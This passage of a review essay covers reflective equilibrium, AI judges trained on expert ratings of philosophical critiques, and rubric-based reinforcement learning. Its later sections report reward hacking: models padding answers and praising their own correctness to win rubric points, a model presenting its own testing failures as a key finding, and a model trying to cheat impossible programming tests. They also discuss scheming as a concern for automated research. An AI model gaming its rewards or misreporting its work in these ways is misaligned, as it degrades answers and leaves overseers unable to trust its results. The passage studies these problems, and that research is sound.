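The first figure leaves out one extremely inconsistent model; including it lowers the figure to 0.19. GPT-4.1 nano was among the most consistent judges, although it had ranked LMCA's critiques no better than chance. Consistency under rewording is therefore a weak guide to whether a judge will agree with the experts. Checks that relate different claims to one another might do better, as they did for forecasts, but this experiment did not include any.

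### Reflective equilibrium

These weak correlations matter less if coherence is part of good reasoning and not merely a sign of it. On that view, a philosopher who removes a contradiction from her beliefs about Chuck has reasoned better, even if nobody can show that she is closer to the truth. The usual method for making beliefs coherent is reflective equilibrium, which John Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and Norman Daniels developed further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes it as a formal version of what moral and political philosophers ordinarily do.

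A philosopher using the method starts with her considered judgements, the moral verdicts she holds calmly and confidently. One of them is that the doctor must not kill Chuck. She looks for a principle that would explain it, such as that killing one person to save five is always wrong. Then she thinks about the runaway trolley and finds she would approve of diverting it towards one person to save five. She can change her mind about the trolley or revise the principle, perhaps so that it forbids only using someone's body to save others. She tests the new principle on more cases and keeps revising until her principles and judgements agree.

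So far this is a narrow equilibrium. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium* compares the principles in a narrow equilibrium to a grammar that describes how a person speaks. In a wide equilibrium, she also has to consider rival moral theories, the arguments for them and relevant facts about the world, which might include evidence about where her intuitions come from. She may revise any of her beliefs, and there is no formula for deciding which to give up.

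The main objection is that people can use the method and end up with prejudices. A slaveholder whose judgements all favour slavery could find principles of natural hierarchy that fit them perfectly. In the 1970s, Peter Singer asked why anyone should trust considered judgements, when they might be left over from abandoned religions or warped views about sex. Daniels replied that seeking a wide equilibrium can overturn even the firmest judgements. This is a good answer to the charge that the method only organises what people already think, because the slaveholder would have to face the case against slavery and the evidence against his beliefs about the people he enslaves. But he decides how convincing that case is, and his other beliefs will influence the decision, so he could consider every argument and still keep his prejudice.

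Training AI models to give more consistent answers can entrench their bad behavior. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani took 108 models that developers had deliberately trained to misbehave and tried seven ways of making their answers more consistent. The results varied considerably.

Revising principles to fit cases can also just make them more complicated. Drucker and Mahowald (2026), in *The Counterexample Game*, took definitions of 20 concepts and had one copy of an AI model repeatedly look for counterexamples while another revised the definitions to handle them. For example, if a bachelor is defined as "an unmarried man", someone might object that the Pope is not a bachelor, and the definition might be changed to "an unmarried man who is free to marry". The definitions grew longer without becoming more accurate. Many of the counterexamples were bad, and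 an AI judge accepted about twice as many of the counterexamples as human experts did.

Some apparent contradictions need no repair. An author may believe every claim in her book and also believe that the book contains a mistake. If she is 99% sure of each of 300 independent claims, the chance that they are all true is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so she should expect a mistake somewhere. Her beliefs conflict only if each one has to be a plain yes or no. *Contradictions and the structure of reasoning* (Johnston, 2022) goes further and argues that reasoning from inconsistent beliefs is generally better than forcing them all to be consistent. If a philosopher can't tell whether her verdict on Chuck or her favourite principle is mistaken, then instead of dropping one at random, she may do better to keep both for now and be wary of conclusions that depend on either.

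## AI models trained on scores for reasoning

Most of the ratings and checks described so far measure existing reasoning. Developers can also use them to train AI models, by rewarding a model when its reasoning scores well. However, a score that was a fair guide to quality can stop being one once a model is trained to raise it, a problem often called Goodhart's law.

Training takes far more scores than experts can supply, so developers usually get them from an AI judge.

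### A judge trained on expert ratings

In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* described an attempt to build such a judge from LMCA, the dataset of expert-rated philosophical critiques. The researchers asked an AI model, Qwen 3.6-27B, to rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9, without reasoning first. A language model assigns a probability to every symbol that could come next, so they could average the ten digits, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 8 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 2 a probability of 10%, its rating is 0.6 × 8 + 0.3 × 7 + 0.1 × 2 = 7.1. This method gives a critique the same rating every time, whereas a model that reasons at length may give a different one on each attempt.

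The researchers could have trained the model to bring this average close to the expert's rating. But then, for a critique that the expert rated 4.5, the model could have put half its probability on 0 and half on 9. They therefore set a target for every digit, using a bell curve centred on the expert's rating y:

qₖ ∝ exp(−(k − y)² / 2σ²)

Here qₖ is the target probability of digit k, and σ sets the width of the curve. Training minimises −Σ qₖ ln pₖ, where pₖ is the model's probability for digit k. This sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. The penalty for a near miss is small, which is sensible because the experts' ratings are uncertain.

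The researchers divided the critiques into training and test sets in five ways, and training improved the model's ranking of the test critiques each time. On average, training closed about half the gap between the model and Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger judge. They also tried training for longer on one of the five divisions. The table shows the weighted ranking error, where lower is better.

| Passes through the training data | Original critiques | Mandarin translations |
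|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| 3 | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
| 12 | 0.0532 | 0.0547 |

Most of the improvement came from recognising bad critiques. One test set contained 100 critiques that the expert had rated 0.1 or lower, 58 by AI models and 42 by people. Before training, the model gave a score of 0.9 or more to 29% of these AI-written critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training, it gave none of the 100 a score that high.

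The untrained model may have overrated AI-written critiques because they sounded fluent and confident. But the researchers had also used AI judges to filter these critiques before adding them to LMCA, so the bad ones that remained may have been those that AI judges tend to overrate. The researchers think this effect was weak, since nobody had selected critiques that Qwen in particular would overrate.

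The researchers tested the trained model on reworded critiques to find out whether it had only memorised turns of phrase. It kept its advantage, so the original wording can't explain the improvement. But rewording had hardly changed the untrained model's ratings either. The untrained model may therefore overrate bad critiques because of some feature that survives a paraphrase, such as the order of the points or the use of stock objections, and the trained model may have learned to mark down the same feature. The translations gave mixed results, with the trained model doing worse than the untrained one on two of the five divisions, perhaps because training had stopped too early. A more direct test would break one logical step in a good critique, leave the rest alone, and see whether the rating drops.

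The researchers haven't yet used this judge to train another model, and they expect that a model trained on its scores would learn many ways to exploit it. Others have trained models on judges' scores in medicine and science.

### Turning a judgement into a checklist

An AI judge asked for one overall score can easily be swayed by length or style. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, split the judgement into yes-or-no criteria instead. The reward for an answer is the weighted share of the criteria that it meets:

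reward = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

In this formula, cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. Avoiding a known pitfall has a weight of 0.9.

Gunjal and colleagues collected about 20,000 questions in medicine and another 20,000 in science. For each question, a strong AI model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, then wrote 16 answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini scored them against the criteria. Training made the higher-scoring answers more likely.

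The best version of the method showed the judge all the criteria and asked for a single overall score instead of using the formula. Compared with training on a plain rating from 1 to 10, it raised scores by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. The smaller gain is better evidence, because GPT-4o-mini was the judge in training and also marked HealthBench, so the model may have learned what that judge scores highly.

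In a further experiment on HealthBench, models scored higher after training with rubrics based on reference answers (35.9%) than with rubrics written without them (32.0%). Philosophers could write reference answers to a conceptual question, but nobody could check that those answers were correct.

### A checklist for moral reasoning

Tests of moral reasoning in AI usually don't assess the reasoning. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 studies and found that 75% compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, while only 15% assessed whether the verdicts were reasonable.

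*MOREBENCH* (2025) applies rubrics to the reasoning itself. It contains 1,000 dilemmas, such as whether to force down an unappealing meal that a friend has cooked out of kindness. Fifty-three experts in moral philosophy wrote 23,018 criteria, at least 20 for each dilemma, and a second expert reviewed each rubric. Each criterion has a weight, from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 100.

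An AI judge applied the criteria to the reasoning that 14 models wrote before answering.

| What the criteria cover | Average share satisfied |
|---|---|
| Avoiding harmful or illegal advice | 81.1% |
| Setting out the reasoning clearly | 53.6% |
| Identifying the relevant considerations | 52.7% |
| Helping the person decide | 50.1% |
| Explaining how the considerations weigh against each other | 47.9% |

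Scores had almost no correlation with the models' results in mathematics, programming or general knowledge, though 14 models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Smaller models often scored higher than larger ones from the same developer. The researchers suggest that small models write out more of their reasoning, which gives them more chances to meet a criterion. A second version of the score, corrected for length, reversed the pattern for several developers.

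Two human experts who checked whether answers met the criteria agreed with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.12 for IBM's crowd workers, who judged the quality of short arguments. But people can more easily agree that an answer mentions a friend's feelings than that it reasons well. Some of the disagreement may have moved to an earlier stage, when the experts chose the criteria.

The researchers also tested whether the rubrics favour one side of a dilemma. For 30 dilemmas, one group of experts wrote high-quality reasoning for a randomly assigned conclusion, and another group argued for the opposite one. The two groups averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference well within chance. This is weaker evidence of neutrality than it looks, because the averages would have been close even if every rubric favoured one conclusion. Random assignment would have given each group the favoured side about half the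 time.

A rubric can also give full marks to bad reasoning. Suppose an AI model has to say whether a doctor should kill Chuck to save five patients.

| Criterion | Weight | What the answer says |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises what is at stake for the patients | +2 | "Five people will die without transplants." |
| Recognises Chuck's right not to be killed | +3 | "But Chuck has a right to live." |
| Considers trust in hospitals | +1 | "Killing him could also make people afraid of hospitals." |
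| Says which consideration matters most, with a reason | +3 | "His right outweighs their lives, because it would be wrong to kill him to save them." |
| Makes a recommendation | +2 | "So the doctor should spare him." |
| Recommends something illegal | −3 | Nothing of the kind |

The answer scores 14 out of 14, but its central step is circular. It says the right outweighs the lives because killing Chuck would be wrong, which is what it was supposed to show. An answer that carefully explained why a person's body isn't available for others to use, but left out trust in hospitals, would score only 13. The rubric's author could add a criterion against circular arguments, but the next bad answer might equivocate or rely on a false analogy instead.

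### Higher scores and worse answers

Researchers had seen the general problem before they used rubrics. *RubricArmor* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which Gao and colleagues trained a model to score well with one automated judge and measured the results with a better one. Past a certain point, further training lowered the scores the model got from the better judge.

Random error in the scores would not make quality fall while scores rise. Suppose a judge's scores have a reliability of 0.5 and an answer scores ten points above average. In standard test theory, the best estimate of its true score is five points above average. Rewarding that answer therefore still rewards quality, but less efficiently. Quality falls while scores rise only if the judge rewards something that makes answers worse, such as padding, and the model learns to produce it.

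Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and scientific questions with either a weak or a strong AI judge. Three leading models from different developers then checked the judges' grading. In the medical training with the weak judge, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit early on, and 65% by the end. The weak judge often gave full credit for half of a two-part criterion, or accepted a remark on the right topic in place of the specific claim required. With the strong judge, the rejected share stayed between 15% and 21%.

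The answers still got worse with the strong judge. The three checkers preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

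Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics were lopsided. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and only 9% rewarded them for avoiding errors or other faults. Their evidence is a correlation, but the explanation is plausible, because it is much easier to list the facts an answer should contain than all the ways it could go wrong.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem in its title to adding up points. If every criterion earns a fixed number of points, a model can miss the one decision that matters and make up the loss on easy criteria. The researchers edited an untrained model's medical answers and found that naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. After training, a model told "My baby has a fever" replied with almost 11,000 characters.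 It failed both of the doctors' criteria for that case, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in text.

The researchers then put the same criteria into groups. A group counted only if the answer met every criterion in it and did nothing that would void the group, such as delaying urgent care. An AI judge scored each model on criteria like those used in training and on separate criteria from doctors.

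| Model | Criteria like those in training | Doctors' separate criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained with points added up | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained with criteria grouped | 35.0 | 36.8 |

Grouping resembles Burgman's proposal that an intelligence report should count as excellent only if its logic is excellent. Grouping recovered some of the loss, but the trained model still did much worse than the untrained one on the doctors' criteria.

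Training on rubrics does not always do harm. In writing and general conversation, two AI judges that saw no rubric both preferred the trained models. In science, one judge preferred the untrained model in 1% of comparisons and the other in 90%. Using either judge alone would have led to a confident conclusion, but the two conclusions would have been opposite.

Models can also learn to praise their own answers. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reports that models gained rubric points by writing that their answers were correct or met the criteria. At one stage of training, a model received full marks for all eight of its answers on 41.2% of the questions, so the rubric could no longer be used to rank those answers.

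### AI judges and their own work

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) names three biases of AI judges that training can amplify: preferences for long answers, for flattery and for answers that include assurances of their own quality. When AI judges compared research proposals, the order of the proposals also affected several judges' choices. A preference for their own output would be a particular problem, because developers often use similar models to write and judge answers.

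Epoch AI tested models on tasks from its own work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to its staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the rubric items, yet Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to respond, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

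Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of the six met the standard for employees, and that models preferred their own output to human work that Epoch's staff had grounds for thinking was better. The same misjudgement may have affected both how the models did the work and how they rated it. For example, a model that treats cluttered charts as informative will draw one and then rate it highly.

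More capable models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) describes a study of 20 models by Jinming Yang and colleagues, in which greater capability did not reduce models' preference for their own output and sometimes increased it. This kind of preference can be small, however. In Garg's *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (2026), models with different trained characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges favoured stories by their own character or model family only slightly.

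### Errors that reviewers don't catch

Bowkis and colleagues argue that human approval, when used as a reward, has a similar weakness, even if the AI model isn't trying to deceive anyone. Suppose a model makes 100 errors in a batch of research papers and reviewers catch 80 of them. Training on the reviewers' verdicts teaches the model to avoid the kinds of errors they catch. The next batch contains 20 errors, and the reviewers catch none of them. The papers are better, but the reviewers no longer see any sign of a problem. Training may also add new errors that look convincing.

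People who want their papers published are under the same pressure, but Bowkis and colleagues think it is stronger for AI models, because developers train them directly on approval. AI models may also make mistakes that no human researcher would make, so reviewers don't think to look for them. For example, a model might choose a file name that reveals the test to the model being tested. Many errors are still easy to catch. When Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.7 programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, it tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time.

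The experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues offer some support for this argument, with the weak AI judge as the reviewer. They also suggest that the problem depends on how good the reviewer is, since the share of undeserved credit did not grow under the strong judge.

A second problem arises when people combine many findings. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers, each with evidence that a new AI system is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). If each paper has a 30% chance of being misleading and their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are misleading is 0.3¹⁰, or about 6 in a million. But if all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and are misleading only when that theory is false, the chance is still 30%, and ten papers provide no more assurance than one. Papers by copies of a single AI model are likely to share assumptions, and the reviewers may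 share them too.

In most sciences, later experiments would eventually expose the mistake. Bowkis and colleagues worry that developers might release a dangerous system before that happens.

### Learning from easier tasks

One approach is to train models on tasks people can check and hope the skill carries over to tasks they can't. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents devise ways to reduce ten failings in AI models, such as deception, using public tests to measure success. The best methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers. This is good evidence that solutions can carry over from one checkable task to another, but it does not show that they carry over to tasks nobody can check.

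The evidence is mixed on whether skills learned from checkable tasks carry over to open questions. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which training on both checkable problems and rubric-scored open questions worked better than training on either alone. But skill in mathematics and programming did not predict scores on *MOREBENCH*. The LMCA judge improved a great deal after training on only 262 critiques in the longest run, which suggests that models may have some ability to assess philosophy that ordinary prompts don't bring out. However, that training used expert ratings of philosophy, not checkable tasks.

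Another response is to split a hard judgement into easier ones, as rubrics do and debate tries to do. Gunjal and colleagues found that criteria helped AI judges of every size tell an answer approved by medical practitioners from a deliberately altered one. But the medical experiments on adding up points show that good criteria can still produce a bad total score.

Bowkis and colleagues see two obstacles to splitting a task into small judgements. The judgements are hard to combine when their errors are related, and experts will still disagree about some of them. They suggest testing such methods on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, so the experts' verdicts can serve as an answer key. Splitting a task is still useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but one part may contain nearly all the difficulty. In the checklist for Chuck, anyone can see whether an answer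 mentions the five patients or makes a recommendation, but deciding whether it gives a good reason for putting his right above their lives is as hard as the original question.
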